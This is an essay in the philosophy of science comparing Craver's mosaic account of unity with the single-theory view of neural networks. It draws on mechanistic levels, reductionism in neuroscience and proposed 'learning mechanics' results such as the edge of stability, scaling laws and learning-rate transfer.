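# Mosaic unity across levels as an alternative to a single theory of neural networks

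## Mechanisms, levels and what it means to unify a science

Mosaic unity is a philosophical account of how a science can be unified without one basic theory. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, developed it for the study of the brain, which anatomists, molecular biologists, physiologists and psychologists investigate with different tools. Artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind chatbots and image generators, raise a similar question about whether their science must end in one theory or whether separate findings about their internal features and circuits, their training and their behavior can unify it in another way.

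Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a single theory of neural networks is on its way, but they concede that the field still lacks a unified framework to explain why networks perform as well as they do. This gap is odd, because engineers write the training procedure themselves. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), engineers specify how models learn, not what they learn.

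Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosophy of biology, and it is easiest to learn there.

### Phenomenon and mechanism

A phenomenon is the capacity or behavior of a system that an explanation has to account for. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organized so that together they produce the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives nearly this definition as the common core of several older, stricter ones. For instance, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, also required a mechanism to run regularly from a starting condition to an end condition. Later authors dropped the regularity requirement to include mechanisms that work only once or occasionally.

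Machamer and his co-authors work through an example from the neuron. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the fluid outside. When a signal passes, the voltage rises to a peak of roughly +50 millivolts. This rise, called depolarization, is the phenomenon. The parts include the cell membrane, positively charged sodium ions, and sodium channels, which are proteins in the membrane that can open a pore through it. One stretch of the channel protein is shaped like a corkscrew and carries evenly spaced positive charges, and another makes a hairpin turn.

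Depolarization spreading from further up the cell repels the positive charges on the corkscrew, so the corkscrew rotates and opens the pore. The protein bends, which moves the hairpins into the pore, and the pattern of charges on them lets sodium through in preference to other ions. Sodium flows into the cell, partly by diffusion and partly because the negative interior attracts it, and the voltage rises.

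Organization matters here in at least three ways. Spatially, the hairpins have to line the pore to select sodium. Temporally, the corkscrew has to turn before any ion can pass. Causally, the voltage acts on the channel, the channel controls the flow of ions, and the flow changes the voltage. The same molecules in a test tube would produce no signal. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, contrast systems organized like this with aggregates, whose properties are the sum of what their parts contribute. The concentration of a fluid is close to an aggregate property, because rearranging the particles doesn't change it.

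A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, and that phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. An explanation of how a neuron repairs its DNA would involve different parts of the cell than an explanation of how it fires, and would leave out most of the sodium channels.

### Levels of mechanism, of size and of description

Mechanisms are nested inside one another. The opening of a sodium channel is a component of depolarization, which is a component of chemical neurotransmission, by which one neuron signals to the next. Neurotransmission is in turn a component of most of what the nervous system does. Within such a nested set, a component is at a lower "mechanistic level" than the whole whose activity it helps produce.

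A component must be inside the whole and also contribute to what the whole does. In Craver's usual experimental test, a part is a component if researchers can change the activity of the whole by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the whole. A neuron's sodium channels pass because blocking them stops the signal and stimulating the neuron opens them. Povich and Craver treat the test as sufficient but not necessary. The walls around a piston, for example, are part of how an engine works even though they do not change while it runs.

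On this definition, levels are local to one mechanism. Povich and Craver observe that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi (a hippocampus is a brain region involved in memory) are at a higher or lower level than horses, since neither is a working part in a mechanism of the other. Different systems may also have different numbers of levels, or different kinds of things at each level; a star and a starfish, for example, decompose differently. How far down an explanation goes also varies with who is giving it. Machamer and colleagues call the stopping place "bottoming out", and note that molecular neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions rather than continuing to quantum physics.

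Mechanistic levels tend to run from small to large because a part can never be larger than its whole, but size does not define them. Although a sodium ion is much smaller than the membrane it crosses, both are components of depolarization and neither is a component of the other, so they are at the same level in the weak sense that the theory allows. Two cells of equal size in different organs may stand in no level relation. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn that claims about mechanistic levels do not carry over to size scales, academic disciplines or degrees of complexity, and that confusing these is a constant risk.

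Mechanistic levels are also often confused with the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical stuff that carries out the procedure. For example, we can describe a pocket calculator as adding numbers, as adding them column by column with a carry, or as switching currents in a certain pattern on its chip. All three describe the whole calculator at work. A single transistor on the chip is only a part of the calculator, so it is at a lower mechanistic level than the adding. On Povich and Craver's reading, Marr's levels are descriptions of the same thing, while mechanistic levels relate a thing to its components.

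Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning (learning in networks with many layers) into a physics, which covers the mathematics of learning, a biology, which covers a model's internal mechanisms, and a psychology, which covers its capabilities, personality and goals. They liken these to Marr's levels. This may well be a useful division of labor, but it doesn't show that the objects of the "physics" are components of the objects of the "biology". Treating these as levels of composition would take a separate argument.

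### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units, often called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, usually come in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from an earlier layer by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common function replaces any negative sum with zero. For example, if a unit has weights 1.5 and −0.5 and receives the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the unit outputs 1.5. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and it outputs 0.

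A **weight** is a number that sets the strength of a connection. An **activation** is the number a unit puts out for a particular input. In an ordinary trained network, the weights stay fixed from one input to the next, while the activations change. Most language models are transformers, which also have more specialized components called attention heads. These carry information between positions in a text, so what the network computes at one word can depend on earlier ones. The last layer of such a model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text.

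Nobody sets the weights by hand. They begin as random numbers, and the network runs on examples from a dataset. A formula called the loss, written *L*, measures how badly it did. The training program then works out the gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, which lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and it moves each weight slightly the other way. With θ for all the weights together, *t* for the step and η for a small positive number called the learning rate, the basic rule is

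θ(*t* + 1) = θ(*t*) − η ∇*L*(θ(*t*)).

Training consists mostly of repeating this many times. Simon and colleagues list the ingredients as the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the task that the loss expresses, and the learning rule. They stress that all of these are open to inspection, and that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory, because the ingredients interact in nonlinear ways across an enormous number of weights. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with much less access to the system they study.

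**Training dynamics** are the changes in a network's weights, and in what those weights compute, during training. **Behavior** is the outputs the network gives in response to inputs, and it includes the network's skills and errors.

The terms for what lies between weights and behavior are less settled. A **feature** is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the example of a curve detector in a vision network, which responds to images that contain a curve. A feature may show up in a single neuron, but often researchers look for it in a combination of them. If a layer has *n* neurons, its activations on a given input are a list of *n* numbers, and so a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Researchers commonly treat a feature as a direction in that space. How far the point lies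 along the direction then measures how strongly the feature is present:

strength = *d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*a*ₙ,

where the *a*'s are the activations and the *d*'s give the direction. A feature that sits in one neuron is the special case in which every *d* but one is zero.

To find such directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few features from a large set. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cautions that this does not give a unique breakdown of what the network is doing. Different sets of features can describe the same activations, so a list of features does not identify a network's parts as firmly as a list of proteins identifies the parts of a membrane.

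A **circuit** is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a graph of the whole network, with neurons as points and weights as the lines between them, a circuit is a portion of the graph. For example, curve detectors feed into later neurons that respond to more complicated shapes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says researchers want the smallest portion of the graph responsible for a given behavior. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains trained networks by finding their features and circuits.

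Whether neural networks have levels of mechanism in Craver's sense is an open question. A network's behavior seems to correspond to the phenomenon in a biological explanation, and the circuit to the mechanism. Philosophers' accounts of mechanism have influenced how some interpretability researchers describe their work, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace the field's background partly to those accounts. But Simon and colleagues note that the field shares only working assumptions about what a mechanistic description is, with no formal definition.

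### Unifying, integrating and predicting

People who call for a unified science may want different things. *Unification Strategies in Cognitive Science* (Miłkowski, 2016) distinguishes unification from integration. Unification means developing general, simple explanations, so that a few of them cover many phenomena. Integration means combining several explanations coherently, as when anatomists and physiologists pool what they know about one mechanism.

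Integration and unification can each happen without the other. Miłkowski's example of integration without unity would join an account of the map of places in a rat's hippocampus to a psychological model of human working memory, the short-term store that people use in mental arithmetic. The result could be free of contradictions, but "working memory" has a different meaning in each account, and combining them explains no more than each did alone. Image generators illustrate the reverse case. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that generators with different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise, and that a few general assumptions about such networks' tendencies predict a good deal of their behavior. This is a step toward unification because one account covers several designs, and it does not require combining findings about the circuits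 inside any of them.

Miłkowski and Nowakowski observe that philosophers who favor mechanistic explanation have mostly studied integration, and Miłkowski complains that some of them then call the result unification. In his terms, mosaic unity is a kind of integration, despite its name. Miłkowski and Hohol (2021), in *Explanations in Cognitive Science*, use "unification" more broadly, so it can include joint efforts and a division of explanatory labor. The choice of word matters little, provided that nobody takes success at integrating findings as proof that a few principles cover them all.

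Prediction is a further aim. A barometer predicts storms but does not explain them. Povich and Craver point out that one can forecast what a system will do by tracking the right correlations, as doctors do in prognosis, without knowing what causes what. Scaling laws are a good example from neural networks. These regular curves relate a network's loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, and they hold well over a wide range. Yet according to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can reliably derive their steepness from first principles in realistic settings.

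Explaining a mechanism does not always make it possible to predict its behavior. Povich and Craver hold that someone who knew all the relevant parts, their organization and the surrounding conditions, and could put all this together, would have to know how the mechanism will behave. Hodgkin and Huxley came close to this for the neuron when they derived the shape of its electrical signal from measured ion concentrations, the behavior of the ion gates and the laws of electrical circuits. Most explanations are far less complete. A researcher may know which circuit produces a behavior on familiar inputs and still be unable to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar one.

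Four positions on the unity of a science differ over which of these aims comes first and how far it can go. On the single-theory view, the findings of a science should ultimately follow from one basic theory. Simon and colleagues hope for such a theory of learning in networks, with physics as their model. On the mosaic view, which Craver sets out in *Beyond reduction*, fields come together by adding constraints to a shared description of a mechanism, and none has to absorb the rest. On the pattern view, unity lies in recurring causal structures, which let the same explanation cover many phenomena in different systems or at different scales. Pluralists accept many partial models that don't fit together into a whole. Their position draws support from arguments such as Weiskopf's in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* (2020) that models of the mind and models of the brain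 may depict different but equally real structures.

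## The single-theory view: reduction in neuroscience and learning mechanics in deep learning

The argument for one basic theory starts from the fact that a brain consists of cells and fluid, which consist of molecules, which consist of atoms. If the parts and their arrangement determine what the whole does, a complete theory of the parts should explain whatever a theory of the whole explains. Sober's *Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999) divides this idea into two claims: a lower-level science can explain every particular event that a higher-level science can explain, and it can also explain every higher-level law. Both claims are about what is possible in principle, so a reductionist does not have to predict an election from particle physics.

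### Six levels and a working hypothesis

The classic statement of the view is Oppenheim and Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), which ranks the things that science studies on six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. In an idealized picture, each level has its own branch of science. One branch reduces another if it explains all the observations that the other explains and is at least as systematic, meaning that any added complexity is matched by added explanation. Oppenheim and Putnam call this a micro-reduction when the reducing branch studies the *parts* of the things that the other branch studies.

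Micro-reduction is transitive. If the behavior of neurons explains the laws of psychology, biochemistry explains neurons, and atomic physics explains the molecules of biochemistry, then atomic physics explains the laws of psychology in principle, even if nobody ever derives one from the other directly. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it would be "fantastic" to expect a direct derivation of even the simplest psychological regularity from subatomic theory. They thought science has to go down one level at a time, without skipping any of their six levels.

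For the steps to end in a single theory, the ladder must have a unique lowest level, so that all the completed reductions arrive at the same branch. Everything above that level must also divide into things from the next level down, and nothing may have a part on a higher level than its own. Oppenheim and Putnam also wanted to rule out trivial reductions. For example, someone could invent a property "Tran", which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then "explain" the transparency of water by saying that all its atoms are Tran. They therefore allow a theory about a given level to use only the vocabulary that scientists normally use for things on that level. With this restriction, whether a reduction exists becomes an empirical question.

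Oppenheim and Putnam cited successes at several levels as evidence. Watson and Crick's model of DNA had just shown how a molecule could carry and copy hereditary information. The nerve nets of McCulloch and Pitts served as evidence for the step from minds to cells. These were networks of idealized neurons that either fire or stay silent, and they could carry out logical operations. They had about 10,000 elements, compared with an estimated 10 billion neurons in the brain, and did not allow for delays or random errors. Simon and colleagues trace the theory of deep learning back to the same idealized neuron. Oppenheim and Putnam also argued that if cells existed before organisms and came together to form them, it is natural to look for the explanation of organisms in cells. As laboratory evidence, they noted that chemists had mixed protein and nucleic acid from a plant virus, neither of them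 alive, and obtained active virus.

They acknowledged that none of this proved that science will become one theory. They recommended the idea as a working hypothesis, partly because it had stimulated so much research, while belief in irreducibility had "yet to yield a single accepted scientific theory". I think this is the strongest form of the case, because it requires only that scientists keep trying to explain things at a lower level.

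### Bridge laws

Oppenheim and Putnam's kind of reduction requires the reducing theory to account for the same observations as the higher theory, but not to translate its vocabulary. Ernest Nagel asked for more in 1961. *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism* (Bickle, De Sousa and Silva, 2022) describes his account as requiring that the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory. The reduced theory often contains terms that the reducing theory lacks, so the deduction needs "conditions of connectability", which later writers usually call bridge laws. It may also need assumptions about the particular situation.

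The standard example is heat. Consider a gas of *N* molecules in a container of volume *V*. If the molecules are tiny and do not attract one another, Newton's laws of motion give the pressure *P* that they exert by bouncing off the walls:

*PV* = (2/3) *N E*,

where *E* is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. Temperature appears nowhere in this equation. The bridge law connects it to the molecules by setting *E* = (3/2) *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. Substituting gives *PV* = *NkT*, the gas law that chemists had found by experiment. The bridge law does more than link two words, since on Nagel's account it can support an identity: the heat of the gas *is* the motion of its molecules.

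A successful reduction would look like this, and few cases outside physics come close. Deducing the psychology of memory would require a bridge law that expresses "remembering a place" in terms of cells or molecules, and nobody has one of comparable precision.

### From molecules straight to behavior

John Bickle, a philosopher who studies how neuroscientists work, thought that they were reducing the mind without any such deductions. In his "ruthless" reductionism, researchers intervene on molecules and track behavior. If changing a molecule in certain neurons reliably changes how an animal behaves, then the molecular pathway, together with the anatomy that connects those neurons to muscles, explains the behavior directly. Ideas about circuits and information processing help researchers decide where to intervene, but they are not part of the finished explanation. Bickle thus skips levels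 that Oppenheim and Putnam considered indispensable.

The experiments that inspired him began in the early 1990s. Alcino Silva and colleagues bred mice without the gene for one form of the enzyme calmodulin kinase II. In slices of the animals' hippocampus, they found impaired long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons. The mice were also worse at learning to find their way in a water maze. Silva's group later disabled two forms of CREB, a protein that helps switch on genes. These mice could still recognize another mouse shortly after meeting it, but not a day later.

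These results establish that the molecules matter, but they do less to show how. *Reduction II*, a set of lecture slides from the University of California, San Diego, objects that a ruthless reductionist shows that a part affects the phenomenon but never puts the mechanism back together. In the CREB work, for example, raising normal mice in isolation for three weeks produced the same loss of social memory as disabling the protein. Bickle took this to suggest that isolation might work through CREB, but two interventions can have the same effect through different mechanisms.

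In later work with De Sousa and Silva, Bickle describes experiments in which mice explored one place and then another, either five hours or several days later, and afterwards received a mild shock in the second place only. Mice that had visited the two places five hours apart later froze with fear in both, while those that had visited them seven days apart froze only where they had been shocked. A receptor protein called CCR5 ends the period in which memories can link. When researchers activated it with light before the second visit, the memories did not link, and mice bred without it linked memories seven days apart. Miniature microscopes on the animals' heads, each following more than 300 neurons, showed that removing the receptor also lengthened the period in which the two memories shared more neurons, an intermediate step between the receptor and the behavior.

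The shared neurons belong in the explanation, because without them we would know only that the receptor matters. Bickle and colleagues conclude that the new tools have freed researchers from the older reductionist logic, and they would stop talking about levels entirely. They still regard the reductionist work of the first two decades as very successful, but they no longer defend linking molecules directly to behavior as a complete explanation.

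### Where the single ladder breaks

The single ladder has a more basic problem, which is that its levels do not fit the human body. Jaegwon Kim, whom Earley quotes in *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry*, called Oppenheim and Putnam's scheme the only one that anyone had worked out with some precision, but he still saw complications in it, such as free molecules in the body. Blood plasma contains water, salts, hormones and proteins that are not inside any cell, so a human body does not divide completely into cells, although the scheme requires this of every multicellular living thing. The body with its plasma does divide completely into molecules, but so does a phone booth, which Oppenheim and Putnam place on the level of molecules.

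They did consider mixed cases, such as "a man in a phone booth". They answered that a complete theory of the booth and a complete theory of the man would together cover the combination. One could say the same of cells and plasma, and physiologists do explain the body this way, with hormones that travel freely in the blood and act on cells. But the theory of the organism then rests on two levels at once. In the mechanism that regulates blood sugar, an insulin molecule that is not part of any cell at the time works alongside whole cells.

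The body still consists entirely of particles, so the example leaves open the claim that a complete physics could in principle explain everything the body does. But the example does rule out a single ranking, fixed in advance for all of nature, that settles which theory should reduce to which. As Craver puts it in *Parts and wholes*, all cells consist of molecules, but it does not follow that all cells are at a higher level than molecules generally. Theories also span multiple levels. The account of spatial memory described in *Levels of sciences and theories* runs from whole memory systems down to the flow of ions through a membrane.

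### Learning mechanics

Artificial networks seem to suit the single-theory view better than brains do, since researchers already know the rule that changes the weights. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues proposed building on this rule to develop a *learning mechanics*, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, modeled on the branches of mechanics in physics. In this analogy, a network moves through the space of possible weights somewhat as a body moves through physical space. Gradients act as forces, and the network comes to rest at a low point of the loss. The proposal rests on five lines of evidence.

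Theorists can already solve some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions, learning proceeds in stages, and the strongest patterns in the data come first. The smallest case has two weights, *a* and *b*, whose product *u* = *ab* should reach a target strength *s*. If the loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)², the weights start out equal and the steps are very small, then

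d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

While *u* is small, it grows roughly in proportion to *e*<sup>2*st*</sup>, so the network learns a strong pattern much sooner than a weak one. Starting from *u* = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 reaches half its final size at about *t* = 1.3, and a pattern of strength 1 at about *t* = 3.5. Ordinary nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. But the solvable models that share real networks' nonlinearity each cover only part of the subject, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no common framework joins these models.

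Further evidence comes from infinite limits. Physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to real gases. Theorists of deep learning similarly study networks with infinitely wide layers, and they found that these networks can learn in two very different ways. In the "lazy" regime, each weight hardly moves, but the tiny changes together change the output. In the "rich" regime, the weights move substantially and the network forms new features. Finite networks behave similarly. In one demonstration, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that mattered. When the multiplier was 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved.

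Many theorists accept what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. It would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that researchers could not get any other way.

The remaining evidence includes simple empirical laws, progress with training settings such as the learning rate, and regularities that hold across very different systems. These regularities include statistical patterns in the data, such as the similar distribution of word frequencies in many languages, and apparent similarities between the internal representations of separately trained networks. Simple laws have often come before their explanations. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton derived them, and Simon and colleagues expect deep learning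 to develop similarly.

They list seven properties that the mature theory should have:

- *Fundamental*: it proceeds from a first-principles description of training, and any interim assumptions eventually receive an explanation from first principles too.
- *Mathematical*: it makes unambiguous quantitative statements.
- *Predictive*: simple, repeatable experiments can check its claims.
- *Comprehensive*: it covers the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights in a single picture, though not in every detail.
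- *Intuitive*: it gives simple insight in preference to technical complexity.
- *Useful*: it reduces the trial and error in choosing settings, guides the design of datasets and gives work on AI safety a firmer basis.
- *Humble*: it is explicit about where it breaks down, which Simon and colleagues expect to happen in many small or handcrafted networks.

The first and fourth matter most for unity, because a collection of accurate formulas could be mathematical, predictive and useful without sharing a foundation. Three results illustrate how far the field has come.

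### The edge of stability

Near the bottom of a valley, the loss often looks like a parabola. For a single weight at distance *x* from its best value, write

*L*(*x*) = ½ *λx*²,

where *λ* is the curvature, or how quickly the slope steepens. The slope at *x* is *λx*, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* moves the weight to

*x* − *ηλx* = (1 − *ηλ*) *x*.

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − *ηλ*, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the curvature. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means *λ* < 2/*η*. With a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature must be below 200.

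| Curvature | Multiplier per step | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | It halves at every step |
| 150 | −0.5 | It changes sign and halves |
| 200 | −1 | It jumps from side to side forever |
| 250 | −1.5 | It changes sign and grows by half |

At a curvature of 250, ten steps multiply the error by almost 58. One would therefore expect training to diverge whenever the curvature exceeds 2/*η*.

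The *sharpness* of the loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. When researchers trained three kinds of network on a standard set of small images, computing each gradient from the full dataset, the sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate. It then hovered at or just above that value while the loss kept falling. This happened across a range of learning rates, and researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

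The parabola explains where the threshold is but not why training can continue there, because on a true parabola the error would keep growing. In a network, the curvature varies from place to place. Suppose it depends on a second weight *y*, so that the loss is ½ *λ*(*y*) *x*². The slope in the *y* direction is then ½ *λ*′(*y*) *x*², where *λ*′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with *y*. Gradient descent therefore moves *y* toward lower curvature, in steps proportional to *x*². When the error swings more widely, the swings move the network to a flatter region, where they die down. Theorists have worked out a general version of this argument, and its predictions of how the weights move closely match experiments.

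This is a success for learning mechanics. Someone who knows only the learning rate can predict where the sharpness will settle, without knowing anything about the images or the features the network has learned. But although theorists have proved that sharpness rises during training in deep linear networks, they have no quantitative explanation that works for realistic networks. The fullest account also applies to gradients computed from the whole dataset, whereas large models train on small random batches, usually with more complicated update rules.

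### Scaling laws

The best-known empirical laws are the scaling laws, which relate loss to resources: network size, data and computing power. Part of the loss may be impossible to remove. Even a perfect model cannot always guess the next word of a text, for instance. The rest is the reducible loss, and within a family of similar networks it falls roughly as a power of the resource:

reducible loss = *A* · *R*^(−*α*),

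where *R* is the resource, *A* is a constant and *α* is the exponent. Multiplying the resource by some factor *k* multiplies the reducible loss by *k*^(−*α*). To halve it, *k* has to equal 2^(1/*α*).

With an exponent of 0.3, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(3.33), or about ten, times the resource. Halving it again takes another factor of ten, or a hundredfold increase in total. The required increase is very sensitive to the exponent. An exponent of 0.5 would require only four times the resource for each halving, while an exponent of 0.1 would require about a thousand times. Anyone planning a large training run therefore has good reason to want to know the exponent, and so far the reliable way to find it is to train a series of smaller models and fit a curve.

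Scaling laws are the most tempting evidence for the single-theory view, but they still lack an established explanation. A network with billions of weights obeys a formula with only a few constants, which suggests to Simon and colleagues that a simple explanation exists. Candidate explanations derive the power law from the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, from the way networks pack many features into few neurons, or from power laws already present in the tasks. Since so many accounts can explain why *some* power law appears, the decisive test would be to calculate the exponent in advance from measurements of the data, the architecture and the update rule. Until an account does this dependably, scaling laws are like Kepler's laws before Newton, which described a regularity without explaining it. The loss is also only an average, so its curve may not show which skills a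 larger model will have.

### Moving a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The learning rate is among the most important settings in training. Engineers traditionally found a good value by trying several, which gets very expensive for large models. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as layers get wider, so a value that works for a small model is too high for a large one.

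A learning rate that works for a narrow layer can be too large for a wide one. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs of about size 1, and one training step moves each weight by 0.001 in the helpful direction. These changes all push the sum the same way, so it moves by 0.1. In a layer with 10,000 inputs, the same step would move the sum by 10, which is likely to be far too much. Dividing the learning rate for those weights by 100 brings the movement back to 0.1. The random starting weights need a different correction for width, because their positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

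Theorists turned this kind of reasoning into a general recipe by writing each setting as a base value times a power of the width. For the learning rate, this is

*η* = *η*₀ · width^*c*.

They then asked which exponents *c* keep training well behaved as the width goes to infinity. Whenever training neither blows up nor stalls, the features either stay frozen, as in the lazy regime, or evolve, as in the rich regime. Under the theory, the better choice is the rich option, called Maximal Update Parameterization (µP), because most tasks require a network to learn features.

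With µP, engineers can try out values of *η*₀ on a narrow model and reuse the best one on a wide model. In experiments with transformers trained on a collection of Wikipedia text, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as the width increased, whereas with the standard convention it decreased. The method works better than the theory so far justifies. The derivation concerns infinite width, but engineers use much narrower networks, so the method's success depends on how quickly the best value of *η*₀ settles as the width grows. Later research suggests that a few summary statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine that value.

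Of the three results, this one most strongly supports the idea of a unified theory. Engineers can set a learning rate using the same infinite-width analysis that separates lazy from rich learning. Similarly, the calculation that explains the edge of stability supports a more general account of how the learning rate affects training, in which gradient descent behaves like a smooth flow with an added penalty on curvature. Learning mechanics has a few such clusters of connected results, but nobody has yet connected the clusters to one another. In particular, there is no established derivation of the exponents of real scaling laws from either of these two.

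### Replies to sceptics

Simon and colleagues answer five objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that some of the regularities a theory must explain appeared only with these networks, and that many more researchers have since joined the field. Major sciences have also usually taken decades to develop. This is a fair answer to anyone who considers the search hopeless, but it gives no positive reason to expect success.

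A harder objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that progress will take a long time. For now they rely on "local theories" of small pieces of the system, which already help with learning rates, designing update rules and tracing a model's outputs to its training data. I find this a convincing defense of the research but a less convincing defense of the single theory, because a sceptic can accept every local theory on the list and still doubt that they will ever combine into one.

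Others say we need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think we need both, and they include the structure of data in their own project. That is reasonable, since a network trained on language learns patterns in that language. But it makes working from "first principles" more demanding, because we know the update rule exactly and nobody has comparable equations for human writing or natural images. Simon and colleagues leave open whether theorists will have to describe a dataset with a model fitted to measurements. If so, part of the theory's foundation would be empirical and might differ between kinds of data.

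They respond to the worry that AI will understand itself before people do by arguing that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight will need a theory people can follow. The second argument is a forecast about a fast-moving technology. It also has little bearing on unity, since a theory found by an AI system would unify the field just as well.

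The last objection is that a model's high-level behavior is what matters, and that a theory of learning is too detailed to capture it. Simon and colleagues concede much of this, and in response they limit what the single theory is supposed to do.

### How much unity the proposal involves

Simon and colleagues divide the field into a physics, a biology and a psychology, with learning mechanics as the physics, and they expect all three to be necessary. They do not claim that anyone will derive a chatbot's personality from equations about training, and they say explicitly that they do not aim to replace interpretability researchers' work on how circuits form.

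Simon and colleagues expect mathematical theory and interpretability research to help each other. Interpretability researchers rely on assumptions that they rarely prove, for example that features correspond to directions in activation space, or that a circuit occupies a limited set of components. A mathematical theory could establish when these assumptions hold. It could also explain why a circuit develops during training, which Simon and colleagues compare to evolution in biology. Interpretability researchers, in turn, give theorists well-defined things to explain. For instance, they discovered that networks trained on certain arithmetic tasks represent numbers using waves, and theorists have since built mathematical models of how this representation develops.

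Simon and colleagues are much more ambitious about the study of learning itself. They want a unified theory that covers training, representations and weights, and they believe the science of deep learning will eventually be built on it. They see statistical and information-theoretic approaches as partners to this theory, and maintain that researchers who use them will be led to study the mechanics of training, because only there can they find out *how* a network comes to prefer simple functions or compress its data.

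Classical reduction is a stronger relation than partnership. If biology reduced to physics in Oppenheim and Putnam's sense, scientists could in principle do without the laws of biology and explain the same observations with physics alone. Simon and colleagues think learning mechanics alone won't be able to answer questions about meaning. Their example is the difference between cats and dogs. Nobody can write down a formula that uses a photograph's pixels to determine which animal it shows, which is why people train networks to do it.

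The two projects also treat parts and wholes differently. A micro-reduction explains a whole by a theory of its parts, but learning mechanics mostly concerns coarse properties of the whole network, such as the loss or the sharpness. A circuit is only part of the network, yet Simon and colleagues describe their theory as the lower-level one, and the comparison with physics reinforces that impression. It would be more accurate to say that learning mechanics is basic because it describes the process that produces circuits rather than what they consist of.

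The researchers proposing learning mechanics list ten open problems that they expect it to solve within the next decade. One is to give "feature" and "circuit" precise mathematical definitions grounded in first principles, which could bring the proposal closer to reduction. Such definitions would serve as Nagel's bridge laws, connecting the vocabulary of interpretability to the equations of training. Theorists might then derive some findings about circuits as physicists derive the gas law. Without such definitions, interpretability and learning mechanics can still inform each other, but only by contributing separate evidence about the same networks.

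## The mosaic view: fields united by constraints on shared mechanisms

Craver thinks fields that contribute separate evidence about the same system can be unified without a single theory. A biochemist and a psychologist can keep their own concepts, tools and problems, as long as their findings constrain the description of one mechanism. That description grows piece by piece, like a mosaic. Craver developed the idea in several papers on memory research and then at length in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007).

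### What a constraint does

Miłkowski (2016), in *Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms*, quotes the book's definition of a constraint as a finding that "shapes the boundaries of the space of plausible mechanisms" or changes how probable the mechanisms in that space are. The space contains every mechanism that might produce the phenomenon, given what is known so far. Researchers usually start with a "how-possibly" description, an account of how the phenomenon could come about. As constraints accumulate, the space shrinks and the account comes closer to a "how-actually" description.

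An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, has become stronger. Researchers consider four explanations and have no reason to prefer any of them, so each starts with a probability of 0.25. Then a physiologist finds that the synapse strengthened within a minute, which is too fast for the cells to have grown a new contact. The other three explanations now have a probability of one third each. Later a chemist reports a result that has a probability of 0.8 if the sending cell releases more transmitter, and only 0.2 under either of the two remaining alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sending cell releases more is

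(⅓ × 0.8) / (⅓ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.2) = 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.67.

| Candidate mechanism | At the start | After the physiologist's finding | After the chemist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sending cell releases more transmitter | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The receiving cell has more receptors | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| The existing receptors are more sensitive | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| The cells have grown a new contact | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

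For this to work, the physiologist and the chemist need a common target but not a common theory. A result can also be consistent with a mechanism without constraining anything. For example, if the chemist's result had a probability of 0.5 under all three remaining mechanisms, the probability of each mechanism would stay at one third.

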